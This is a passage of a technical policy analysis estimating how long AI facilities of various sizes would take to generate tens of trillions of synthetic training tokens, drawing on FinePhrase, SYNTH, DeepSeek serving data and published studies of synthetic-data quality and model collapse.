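Hugging Face's production run for FinePhrase gives a measured value for these losses combined. At the benchmark speed of 9,200 tokens per second per GPU for SmolLM2-1.7B, 100 H100s should have needed about 6 days to write the dataset's 486 billion tokens. They took about two weeks, so u was roughly 0.4. The total time is not enough to determine how much of the loss came from waiting, failures or pages that were slower to rewrite than those in the benchmark.

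Over the two weeks, each chip averaged about 4,000 tokens per second, which cuts FinePhrase's 30-fold speed advantage over REWIRE to about 13-fold.

A facility whose operator gives the job priority should do better than 0.4. Epoch AI reports that large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Power use is only a rough guide to the fraction of time chips spend working. Idle chips still draw some power, so that fraction could be lower than the fraction of power used. It could also be higher, because busy chips may draw less than their rated power when they spend much of their time reading memory.

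### One day of serving at DeepSeek

DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models to users, starting at noon Beijing time on February 27, 2025, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. The models received 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of which already had cached keys and values, and generated 168 billion output tokens. The service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

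The average output per chip was therefore

168 billion / (226.75 × 8 × 86,400) ≈ 1,070 tokens per second

Adding the input tokens would give about 4,950, which is 4.6 times too high for r.

Benchmarks give much higher figures, even on similar hardware. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025), the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, reported 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-chip server, or about 2,790 per chip. That is 2.6 times DeepSeek's average.

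Much of this gap arises because the two figures cover different sets of servers. LMSYS ran prefill and decode on separate servers, and its output figure covers only the decode servers. DeepSeek also separated the phases and reported about 14,800 output tokens per second for each decode server. At that speed, about 131 servers would have produced the day's output, leaving about 95 to process prompts. The average of 1,070 per chip includes both groups, as an estimate for a whole facility should.

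Applying LMSYS's speeds to DeepSeek's entire workload gives a fairer comparison. LMSYS measured 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per server. At those speeds, 59 servers could have processed the 266 billion input tokens that DeepSeek had to compute, and another 87 could have generated the output. The total of 146 servers is 64 percent of the number DeepSeek used.

A chat service cannot always fill its batches, which explains part of the remaining difference. DeepSeek also had to keep replies reasonably fast, and its users received 20 to 22 tokens per second on average. The average conversation may also have been longer than LMSYS's test prompts of 2,000 tokens, which would mean reading larger caches. A corpus job with short prompts and a long queue would avoid many of these losses, so 0.64 probably underestimates u for a dedicated fleet.

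DeepSeek's 1,070 tokens per second already includes these losses, so multiplying it by u would make the estimated time too long.

DeepSeek's speed is now mainly of historical interest. In MLPerf's offline test, a GB300 runs DeepSeek-R1 at 9,393 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Output per H100-equivalent is therefore rising, at least for agents, so applying DeepSeek's speed to a 2026 fleet would overestimate the generation time. The ratio of real to benchmark output is less likely to change with each generation of chips.

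### How much capacity users leave free

Demand for a chat service rises by day and falls at night, so an operator with enough chips for the busiest hour has spare chips at many other times. DeepSeek ran its models on all of its available servers during the day and, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), moved some of those servers to research and training at night.

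At the peak, 278 servers were serving users, compared with an average of 226.75. About 18 percent of peak capacity was therefore free when averaged over the full day, equivalent to about 410 chips working around the clock. An agreement that bans large training runs would remove one of the main uses for this spare capacity. Generating a corpus would suit it well, because the operator could pause the job whenever users returned and resume it the next night. The operator could then devote a share of about 0.2 of its capacity to generation without taking any from users.

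That value is probably low for a company that also develops models. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI split its 2025 computing capacity roughly evenly between R&D and serving its models. If an agreement stopped most of the research, it would free up to half of such a company's capacity for other work. Estimating s from the nightly dip in demand alone would leave out this capacity and overestimate the time needed to generate the text.

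The freed chips might not be used to generate a corpus. Inspectors might require the operator to switch some off, and paying customers could use others. Epoch AI described the supply of AI computing capacity in 2026 as tight and reported that prices per chip-hour had risen about 30 percent that year. A commercial operator would therefore give up revenue to generate a corpus, at least while demand stays strong. A government that wanted a stockpile could accept that loss and set s close to 1. The owner of 16 H100s who has no customers could also set s close to 1, since they would lose no revenue.

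The FinePhrase value of u may already include time when the chips were running other work. Combining it with a low s could count the same sharing twice and make the estimated time too long. For a job that runs only at night, s should account for the hours lost to users and u only for problems during the remaining hours.

The estimates use these values:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
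| Utilization, u | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share, s | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The low value of u comes from FinePhrase. The middle value is close to DeepSeek's 0.64 and to the bottom of Epoch's range for power draw, and the high value is the top of that range. The values of s correspond to using the nightly surplus alone, the capacity that research once took, and the whole facility.

The product of u and s ranges from 0.08 to 0.8. This tenfold spread is much wider than the uncertainty about N at a site like Colossus 2, so an outside analyst would learn more from a few weeks of the operator's usage logs than from a more exact chip count.

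## Discounting for tokens that would not help train a model

Throughput benchmarks count every token a generator writes, including unfinished solutions and made-up facts. Yield (y in the formula) is the fraction of tokens kept after filtering and deduplication, and is plausibly between 0.35 and 0.95 for most text. Only training experiments can measure how much the kept tokens help train a new model.

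### Four ways to generate a corpus

Leading developers mostly use rephrasing, according to *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from DatologyAI, the company that prepared Trinity's data, and introduces a rephrasing method called BeyondWeb. Rephrasing requires many source documents because every prompt includes one. FinePhrase contains 1.35 billion texts averaging 360 tokens. If Hugging Face rewrote every page in all four of its formats (mathematics problem, list of questions and answers, table and tutorial), it used about 340 million pages. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would take 14 billion pages. An operator with fewer good pages would have to write more versions of each.

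Seed expansion gets much more text out of each source. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the company Pleias generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Pleias cut the articles into segments totaling about 80 million tokens and had a model write questions about each segment 100 times, varying the difficulty, style, language and intended reader. Another model then answered each question with the source paragraph and a related one in its prompt. SYNTH has about a thousand tokens per source token, although some of its exercises, such as creative writing, do not draw on the articles. At the same ratio, the 9 billion tokens of English Wikipedia would expand to about 9 trillion.

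A corpus can also consist of reasoning traces, in which the generator writes out the steps to an answer. The operator needs problems and, ideally, a way to check the results. For SYNTH's arithmetic exercises, Pleias took about 3,000 problem templates, changed the numbers at random and recalculated the solutions. Such templates can supply any number of problems, but the problems will resemble one another.

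In free generation, the prompt contains little more than a topic, and the generator relies on what it learned in training. Cosmopedia, a collection of 39 million synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, is an openly available example. This method needs almost no source text, but it does the least to keep the output accurate and varied. Maini and colleagues list limited diversity, gaps in coverage and invented content among its weaknesses.

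### Choosing a value for yield

The values of y below rely on two audits of small samples rather than discard rates from large corpora, because the size of a released dataset does not show how much text its makers discarded.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a model with about a billion parameters turn 1,000 web documents into exercises such as questions and answers. A second model graded the outputs and found that 34.8 percent contained a relevant question with a correct answer drawn from the source, 57 percent contained wrong or unsupported answers, and the rest contained off-topic questions. After Yu and Xiong trained the generator with rewards for quality and faithfulness to the source, the faithful share rose to 96.1 percent.

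That improvement is probably overstated, because the same judge supplied the reward during training. As an independent check, Yu and Xiong measured how well the names in each exercise matched those in its source. Of the untrained generator's outputs, 62 percent scored above 80 percent, compared with 76 percent of the trained generator's. A larger generator would presumably also have made fewer errors without special training.

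In the other audit, Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two small generators. Every output from Qwen3-1.7B contained both a problem and a solution, but only 68 percent of those from SmolLM2-1.7B had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to what they call template collapse in Qwen3's output, where 115 of the 1,000 texts began with the same introduction, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

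A filter for complete, tidy solutions would therefore have discarded a third of the better dataset and kept all of the worse one. This shows that a strict filter can lower y without selecting better text, though it does not show that the incomplete solutions were harmless, since the two generators differed in other ways. Deduplication would not have solved the problem either, because it detects near copies, and texts can follow the same template while differing in most of their words.

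The estimates use these values:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, y | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Tokens to generate for each trillion kept | 2.9 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.05 trillion |

The low value assumes a strict accuracy check on the output of a small, untrained generator. The middle value is close to SmolLM2's share of complete solutions, and the high value suits a well-trained generator or light filtering. Both audits counted documents, so their results apply to tokens only if the discarded documents are about as long as the rest.

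Using the 90 percent discard rate of some strict web filters would make y much too low, because that rate applies to human text, not synthetic text. The estimated time would be about seven times as long as with the middle value. Forgetting to count planning text like REWIRE's would make y much too high. If the plan is as long as the final text and the makers discard it, y cannot exceed 0.5, even if every final text is perfect.

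Checking the text also takes chip time, but usually not much. Yu and Xiong's judge has 1.7 billion parameters. Running it over every prompt and output would add about 5 percent to the arithmetic of a generator with 37 billion active parameters, but would roughly double the arithmetic of a generator as small as the judge.

### Does adding synthetic text help?

Researchers measure how useful synthetic text is for training by training similar models on different data and comparing the results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of such experiments. The table compares it with the four studies already introduced. The last column estimates the training compute for each study's most demanding run, using 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

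| Study | Sizes of the models trained | Most demanding run | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8.6 × 10^21 |
| Kang and colleagues | 0.1 to 3 billion | 1 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Yu and Xiong | 0.4 to 2 billion | 2 billion parameters, 70 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10^20 |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 0.5 to 6.2 billion | 6.2 billion parameters, 21 billion tokens | 7.8 × 10^20 |
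| *It's All Training* | 0.06 to 13 billion (1 billion active) | 0.6 billion parameters, 158 billion tokens | 5.6 × 10^20 |

Even the largest run used less than a hundredth of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow, and less than a thousandth of what training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. All the runs fall below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require permission. Unless the draft's separate restrictions on research covered these experiments, they could continue under the agreement, and a facility's operator could use them to improve its prompts.

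Kang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model rephrase web pages, mixed the results with ordinary web text, and measured how well the trained models predicted other English text. The speedup of 5 to 10 times that Hugging Face cites came from training on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text, with larger amounts of training data. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so the gain over a carefully filtered corpus would probably be smaller.

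BeyondWeb's measured advantage depends on the dataset it is compared with. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb data needed 7.7 times fewer tokens to match one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, and 2.7 times fewer to match one trained on the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. Some of the advantage may come from the source pages, since Maini and colleagues applied BeyondWeb to a selected, high-quality part of DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset. DatologyAI, which developed BeyondWeb, sells data preparation and has not released the BeyondWeb data. When Niklaus and colleagues tried two of BeyondWeb's simpler prompts, for continuing and summarizing a page, neither produced better results than plain DCLM text.

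Their own four formats did better. In a test with 1.2-billion-parameter models, plain DCLM text gave an average benchmark score of 13.8. Mixes of half synthetic and half high-quality web text scored between 14.3 and 15.3, depending on the format, and the best version of FinePhrase reached 17.2. Rephrasing also made low-quality pages useful, since replacing half of the high-quality web text with rewritten versions of them raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0.

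Studies disagree about the best proportion of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found about 30 percent best for rephrased text, although their detailed search tested nothing between 20 and 50 percent. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60 to 80 percent. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts ordinary text, which favors training on ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which ask questions, and they acknowledge that training on text in a similar format can raise scores without the text being better in general. Their models also did worse than the DCLM model on tests of everyday common sense. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, 30 percent would be 6 trillion synthetic tokens, and 60 to 80 percent would be 12 to 16 trillion.

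Yu and Xiong simulated the situation of a developer who has run out of human text. They gave a 1.1-billion-parameter model 2.2 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of the amount usually considered optimal for its size. Training on repeated passes through that text until the model stopped improving gave an average accuracy of 51.7 percent. Adding rephrased and reformatted versions raised it to 55.8 percent, slightly above the 55.6 percent of a model trained on 57 billion tokens of fresh web text. This is the strongest evidence here that synthetic text can replace missing human text, though only for very small models. Part of the gain came from rewards that steered the generator toward material the model had not yet learned. Text generated in advance could not be tailored to a future model in this way.

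Training on synthetic text alone is possible, but the evidence on how well it works conflicts. In *It's All Training*, a 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. Even with extra training in answering questions, the other models scored no better than chance on MMLU. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, however, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. SYNTH consists largely of questions with reasoning and answers, so a small model trained on it may learn to take tests sooner than it learns to use language more generally.

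Pleias also trained the model on SYNTH without the reasoning traces. Its multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3 to 22.0 percent, mostly in truthfulness and specialized reasoning. An operator who judged the traces only by multiple-choice tests might wrongly leave them out.

### How large a generator does the job need?

For rephrasing, a small generator seems to be enough. Maini and colleagues compared generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on the generators' output averaged 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 percent, compared with 45.5 percent without synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a generator with 1 billion parameters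 did as well as one with 27 billion, even when the model trained on its output had 6.2 billion parameters. One elaborate prompt, which asked for planning, did benefit from a larger generator with 4 billion parameters.

A generator's general ability also poorly predicts how useful its text is for training. Maini and colleagues compared four generators and found that the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text, though the results for all four were within about one percentage point. An earlier study, *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, found larger differences between model families than between model sizes.

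For a corpus of rephrased pages, the high values of r are therefore more realistic than the middle ones. On H100s, that means 9,000 tokens per second per chip instead of 2,000, which cuts generation time by a factor of 4.5. These results do not extend to free generation or original reasoning, where the generator must supply the content. They also do not show what a model near the frontier would gain from a better generator.

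### Would it still help at tens of trillions of tokens?

None of the five studies trained a model on more than a trillion tokens. Kang and colleagues fitted curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and the curves predicted the results at 200 billion to within half a percent. They then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times the length of the longest run they used to check the method, and mixes with rephrased text kept their advantage. When they extrapolated to larger models instead, synthetic text looked less favorable, and a mix that was two-thirds synthetic fell slightly behind one that was one-third synthetic.

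In the longest run, Maini and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. A dataset of rephrased questions and answers helped early on, but its advantage then leveled off. BeyondWeb, which uses many formats and styles, kept extending its lead over plain web text. An operator who wants 20 trillion useful tokens would therefore need widely varied prompts as well as enough chips. Trinity Large, which Arcee may have trained on about 7 trillion synthetic tokens, shows that a developer can use text on this scale. Measuring how much the synthetic text added would require a matching model trained only on human text.

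The supply of source text also limits how much useful text a facility can generate. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, rewriting the same documents stopped helping after three rounds, even though they retrained the generator each time. *It's All Training* calls SYNTH's set of articles a "hard ceiling" on its models' knowledge. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer 67 percent of questions about subjects outside those articles, compared with 20 percent for subjects inside them. When it did answer, its accuracy was 62 percent on outside subjects, down from 82 percent on those the articles covered.

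An operator who runs out of high-quality pages to rewrite can rewrite ordinary ones, and the result will be only modestly less useful for training. In a test by Maini and colleagues, a training mix scored 49.2 percent with rewritten high-quality pages, 48.6 percent with rewritten ordinary pages, and 45.6 percent with ordinary pages that were not rewritten. The later trillions of tokens in a corpus would therefore probably be worth somewhat less than the first, but would still have some value. How quickly that value would fall at 20 trillion tokens is unknown.

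### Model collapse and a frozen generator

The best-known objection to synthetic training data is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). In the basic experiment, researchers train a model, train a second model on a dataset generated by the first, and so on. The models get worse with each generation and lose rare material first.

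*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies simple versions of this process, some with only 100 samples per generation. If one text in a hundred mentions a rare disease, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37 percent chance of containing no mention of it. A model trained only on that sample would not learn to mention the disease, and neither would any later generation. In a sample with as many texts as FinePhrase, something that occurs about once in 1.35 billion texts has the same 37 percent chance of being missed. A single large sample therefore loses little by chance. Serious damage requires many generations, or a generator that already underrepresents rare material.

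The effect also depends on discarding the original data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that later work proposed a simple remedy of keeping some of the human text and adding the generated text. Developers of large models already do this. Rephrasing also helps prevent the effect, because every prompt includes a document that the generator did not produce.

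Some researchers have made the stronger claim that a single round of training on synthetic text does harm even if it makes up only 1 percent of the data. Kang and colleagues note that the supporting experiments used a model with 124 million parameters and a dataset of children's stories. In their own larger tests, models trained on a mix of rephrased text and web text showed no sign of degradation, contrary to the claim. Synthetic textbooks did produce patterns like those the theory predicts. Models trained on a mix with two-thirds textbooks did worse than those trained on web text alone, while a mix with one-third did better after about 20 billion tokens of training.

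A facility that generates from one frozen model does only one round of generation, so errors do not accumulate across rounds. But one round can still narrow the range of the text. When Yu and Xiong sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning, only 42 percent of the rephrased versions from an untrained generator stayed in the same group as their source, compared with 99 percent from their trained generator. The trained generator's output was still somewhat more predictable than human text.

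A frozen generator also makes the same mistakes throughout a corpus. If it gets a point of chemistry wrong, it may repeat the error in thousands of differently worded texts, and deduplication will keep them all. Generating more text with the same model cannot correct this, so the operator would need to put reliable sources in the prompts, check the output by separate means, or add a second generator with different weaknesses. The original form of model collapse would become a concern only if someone trained a new model on the corpus, used it to write the next corpus, and discarded the human text.

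### Can a model surpass its generator?

A group that wants to build a model more capable than any existing one needs to know whether training on an existing model's text can produce a model better than the one that wrote it. The five studies offer little direct evidence on this. Maini and colleagues report that four of their generators scored between 59.6 and 66.6 percent on general benchmarks, while the models trained on the generators' text scored about 49 to 50 percent. The trained models had only a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training, so their lower scores do not show how capable a larger model trained on more of this text could become.

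There is no obvious reason for the generator to limit a model trained on rephrased text, because the facts come from the source documents and the model also trains on human text that the generator did not write. A telecommunications experiment in *It's All Training* shows a model gaining knowledge from documents in this way. Pleias expanded about 93 million tokens of technical standards and encyclopedia text into 460 million tokens of exercises. Training on them raised a 600-million-parameter model's accuracy on a telecommunications test from 41.6 to 56.7 percent. Such a model can learn things that its generator would get wrong from memory, but only things that were already in the documents.

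Free generation is different because everything in the text comes from the generator. A new model can learn to use that knowledge more efficiently, but the text gives it no facts beyond the generator's own. In one comparison by Maini and colleagues, a model trained on plain summaries of web pages by an 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.7 percent. A model trained on textbooks and stories that a larger model had written from memory scored hardly higher, at 47.1 percent.

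When software can check the answers to reasoning problems, a model can produce training data that is more reliable than its usual output. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten. If the operator has it try thousands of such problems and keeps only the correct solutions, a new model trained on them might solve the same kind of problem much more often. This works for mathematics and programming, but much less well for fields where answers are hard to check, and it cannot produce solutions that the original model never finds.

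The improvement comes with a lower yield. In this example, y is 0.1 if failed attempts are as long as successful ones, so the facility must generate 10 trillion tokens for every trillion it keeps. For a corpus of checked solutions to hard problems, the generator's success rate is therefore a better value for y than any in the table.

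## Calculating how long a corpus takes and checking the answer

A facility with 10,000 H100s running gpt-oss-120b would take about 151 days to generate 20 trillion usable tokens if it used a tenth of its capacity, or about 15 days if it used all of it. These times, like the others calculated with the formula below, are original estimates, not published figures. The few finished projects that disclosed their chip-hours suggest that the method is accurate to within a factor of about two when the generator is known, but the range is much wider when it is unknown.

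### A worked example

The example facility is the smaller of the two fleets that outsiders could probably find. Each of its chips generates 6,117 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face's benchmark. Utilization and yield are both 0.5, somewhat below their middle values of 0.6 and 0.7. The share is 0.1, half of what a chat service could spare from the nightly dip in demand alone, so customers would hardly notice the job.

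| Step | Calculation | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 at benchmark speed | 6,117 × 86,400 | 529 million |
| The whole fleet | × 10,000 | 5.29 trillion |
| After idle time and failures | × 0.5 | 2.64 trillion |
| The tenth given to the corpus | × 0.1 | 0.264 trillion |
| What survives filtering | × 0.5 | 0.132 trillion |

At 0.132 trillion tokens a day, the facility would generate one trillion tokens in 7.6 days and 20 trillion in 151 days. With the middle values for all three discounts, including a share of 0.5, the 20 trillion tokens would take 18 days.

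The first line of the table is useful for catching errors. An H100 running a good mid-sized generator produces about half a billion tokens a day before any discounts. If an estimate implies several billion a day per chip, it probably includes prompt tokens or is based on the output of a whole server instead of one chip.

The job would also be cheap. It would use about 3.6 million H100-hours, which would cost $11 million at the $3 per hour that Hugging Face assumes. Buying the chips would cost around $310 million at the 2025 price that MIRI's draft implies.

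### Sixteen chips that nobody has to declare

At the full benchmark speed, 16 H100s running gpt-oss-120b would write about 3.1 trillion tokens in a year if they never stopped and no text was filtered out. With the middle values for utilization and yield, and no other users, the owner would keep about 1.3 trillion tokens a year. At that rate, one trillion tokens would take about nine months and 20 trillion about 15 years.

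A single owner below the draft's threshold could therefore generate a substantial part of a corpus in a year, but not all of it. Sixteen such owners together could generate 20 trillion tokens in a year. Newer chips would make little difference for gpt-oss-120b, because the threshold allows only about six GB300s. At 16,635 tokens per second each, they would generate almost exactly as much text as 16 H100s.

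### Times for four fleets and three sizes of generator

The next table uses the middle values throughout (u = 0.6, s = 0.5 and y = 0.7). Its three columns correspond to the high, middle and low values of r:

- The small generator has between 2 and 8 billion parameters and writes 9,000 tokens per second on an H100 or 20,000 on a GB300.
- The medium generator has tens of billions of active parameters and writes 2,000 or 9,000.
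- The frontier-class generator writes 500 or 3,000.

The last pair is the least certain, because the leading developers do not disclose how large their closed models are.

Each cell gives the days needed for 1 trillion tokens, then for 20 trillion.

| Fleet | Small generator | Medium generator | Frontier-class generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 383 / 7,700 | 1,720 / 34,400 | 6,890 / 138,000 |
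| One GB300 rack (72 chips) | 38 / 765 | 85 / 1,700 | 255 / 5,100 |
| 1,000 H100s | 6.1 / 122 | 28 / 551 | 110 / 2,200 |
| 1,000 GB300s | 2.8 / 55 | 6.1 / 122 | 18 / 367 |
| 10,000 H100s | 0.6 / 12 | 2.8 / 55 | 11 / 220 |
| 10,000 GB300s | 0.3 / 5.5 | 0.6 / 12 | 1.8 / 37 |
| 100,000 H100s | 0.06 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 5.5 | 1.1 / 22 |
| 100,000 GB300s | 0.03 / 0.6 | 0.06 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 3.7 |

A facility with 10,000 chips of either type would generate 20 trillion tokens within eight months, even with the slowest generator. With 1,000 H100s, the same corpus would take four months with a small generator and six years with a frontier-class one. The 16-chip fleet would need 94 years with a medium generator, or half that if its owner used the chips for nothing else.

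With a medium generator, one GB300 rack would write a trillion tokens in about twelve weeks and 20 trillion in almost five years. A Vera Rubin rack would take 48 days and 2.6 years respectively, based on the 16,000 tokens per second that NVIDIA's preview entry suggests.

The rows aren't a fair comparison of the two chips, because their rates come from different models. For example, the small generator has 1.7 billion parameters on the H100 and 8 billion on the GB300.

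If generating the text takes less than a day, the chips would not limit how soon the project finishes, because preparing source pages, testing prompts and filtering the output would take longer.

### Which input matters most

The sensitivity analysis starts from 10,000 H100s running a medium generator, which need 55 days to generate 20 trillion tokens. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at their middle values. The range for N is a factor of 1.5 because an outside count can be off by that much.

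| Input | Range | Days for 20 trillion tokens | Slowest divided by fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, r | 500 to 9,000 | 220 to 12 | 18 |
| Share, s | 0.2 to 1 | 138 to 28 | 5 |
| Yield, y | 0.35 to 0.95 | 110 to 41 | 2.7 |
| Accelerators, N | 6,700 to 15,000 | 82 to 37 | 2.2 |
| Utilization, u | 0.4 to 0.8 | 83 to 41 | 2 |

Throughput matters most, mainly because it depends on which generator the operator picks. The share comes second. An operator can change both without buying any chips. The number of chips is the easiest factor for inspectors to count, but it has one of the smallest effects.

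If N is known to be 10,000 and the other four inputs all take their most favorable values, the corpus takes 3.4 days. If they all take their least favorable values, it takes 4.5 years. That range is too wide to be of much use, and it is also unlikely that every input would err in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. A standard way to combine them is to square the logarithm of each input's range, add the squares and take the square root. Around the geometric midpoints of the ranges, this gives the following estimates for 20 trillion tokens:

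| Fleet | With H100s | With GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators | 4 months to 12 years | 7 weeks to 2.2 years |
| 10,000 accelerators | 13 days to 14 months | 5 days to 12 weeks |
| 100,000 accelerators | 1 to 44 days | 12 hours to 8 days |

These ranges are better summaries than any single number, but the assumption of independence is doubtful for a deliberate stockpile. A government in a hurry would probably choose a fast generator and give it the whole facility, which makes the fast end of the ranges more relevant in that case.

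Knowing which model generates the text narrows the estimate more than any other single fact. For 10,000 H100s, the full range is 3.4 days to 4.5 years, but it shrinks to 5 to 135 days if the model is known to be gpt-oss-120b.

### The compute behind SYNTH

SYNTH, the corpus that Pleias expanded from Wikipedia articles, offers the best independent check, because Pleias added up every job on its cluster. According to *It's All Training*, all the work related to SYNTH took 16,044 H100-hours, of which 6,144.6 went into producing the final corpus. The corpus has almost 80 billion tokens, so the implied rate is

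80 billion / (6,144.6 × 3,600) ≈ 3,600 tokens per second per H100

Pleias fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B to write most of the text and used Qwen3-8B for arithmetic. Scaling Hugging Face's speeds for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B by model size suggests that a 12-billion-parameter model should reach 3,900 to 4,300 tokens per second. SYNTH's rate is 84 to 93 percent of that.

The middle values for utilization and yield would have predicted 42 percent, so the formula would have overestimated SYNTH's chip-hours by a factor of about two. There are three likely reasons. Chip-hours exclude the time a job spends waiting for a machine, which u is meant to cover. Pleias' prompts for its main task contained a question and two paragraphs, which take less time to process than the web pages in the benchmark. Some of SYNTH's exercises include up to ten retrieved passages, and if the 80 billion tokens include those passages,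 the models generated fewer tokens than the calculation assumes.

The arithmetic rate gives a second check. A model with 12 billion parameters needs about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to generate 80 billion tokens. That is 9 percent of the maximum the H100s could have performed in 6,144.6 GPU-hours at 16-bit precision. Gemma-3-27B reached the same percentage of the maximum in the benchmark.

Secondhand figures can be quite inaccurate. Niklaus and colleagues list SYNTH at 4,000 GPU-hours, which would imply about 5,600 tokens per second. The cluster records that Pleias compiled are the better source.

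Including development runs, generation took 10,804 GPU-hours, about three-quarters more than the final corpus alone. Pleias also paid for 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used the answers to fine-tune the generators. Those answers came to 133 million tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the corpus. An operator could therefore use a frontier model to help prepare a small generator, with almost no additional chip time, and then produce the corpus at the small model's speed.

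### Hugging Face's experiments and three other datasets

Hugging Face reports that its 90 experiments together generated over a trillion tokens in 12.7 GPU-years. That averages about 2,500 tokens per second per GPU, a little over a quarter of the 9,200 it measured for its preferred model.

Most of this difference does not come from waste. The experiments used generators with up to 27 billion parameters, and slow models pull the average speed down because they take up most of the chip time. Writing 10 billion tokens takes 13 GPU-days at SmolLM2-1.7B's benchmark speed and 67 at Gemma-3-27B's. Together the two jobs average 2,900 tokens per second, while the midpoint of the two speeds is almost 5,500. The 12.7 GPU-years may also include work other than generation.

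GPU time depends on the prompt as well as the model. Niklaus and colleagues used the least GPU time, 8 GPU-days, when SmolLM2-1.7B turned pages into tables. They used the most, over 15 GPU-months or about 57 times as much, when Gemma-3-27B followed REWIRE's prompt, which asks for a plan before the rewrite. The benchmark speeds of the two models differ by a factor of only about five. The prompts probably account for much of the remaining difference, since tables are short and plans add text.

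The table below sets the finished projects beside the nearest benchmark. The benchmark speeds for SYNTH and REWIRE are scaled from other models.

| Project | Tokens | H100-hours | Tokens per second per H100 | Share of benchmark speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 80 billion | 6,145 | 3,600 | 84–93% |
| REWIRE | 400 billion | 352,000 | 316 | 48% |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | about 33,600 | 4,000 | 44% |
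| Cosmopedia | 25 billion | over 10,000 | under 700 | no comparable benchmark |

The middle values of u and y multiply to 0.42, which is close to the results for REWIRE and FinePhrase. This agreement is weaker evidence than an independent check would be, because the inputs are partly based on those two projects. Cosmopedia's speed was low, but it dates from 2024, and old projects are a poor guide to what current software can do.

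FinePhrase's losses also look partly avoidable. In early versions of Hugging Face's software, one document that the server rejected could crash a worker and lose its progress. After a restart, a worker sometimes spent hours rereading its records of finished work. Workers also collided when they saved their results at the same time. The team fixed these problems with more than a dozen changes and released the software, so the next operator should lose less time, though competition for the cluster would still cause delays.

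The only documented project near the scale of the targets is the generation of 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, which the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes as one of the largest publicly documented efforts of its kind. According to DatologyAI, the clusters used for it peaked at 2,048 H100s. At a utilization of 0.6, that many chips would generate 8 trillion raw tokens in about 8 days with a small generator or 38 days with a medium one. If the clusters were below their peak for much of the time, the real job must have taken longer than the formula gives for its generator. Without the chip-hours, this comparison can only test whether the formula's estimates are plausible. Still, the project shows that a commercial data company has already done a job of this size with at most a few thousand chips.

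### When the estimate fails

The table's times are much too short for long reasoning traces. The medium rate for the GB300 comes from DeepSeek-R1 solving benchmark problems. If the average context grew from about 4,000 tokens to 32,768 and speed fell in proportion to the ceiling, the rate would drop from 9,000 to about 2,000 tokens per second. If, in addition, only one attempt in ten reached a correct answer, the yield would be 0.1. Ten thousand GB300s would then need about 390 days to keep 20 trillion tokens, compared with 12 days in the table.

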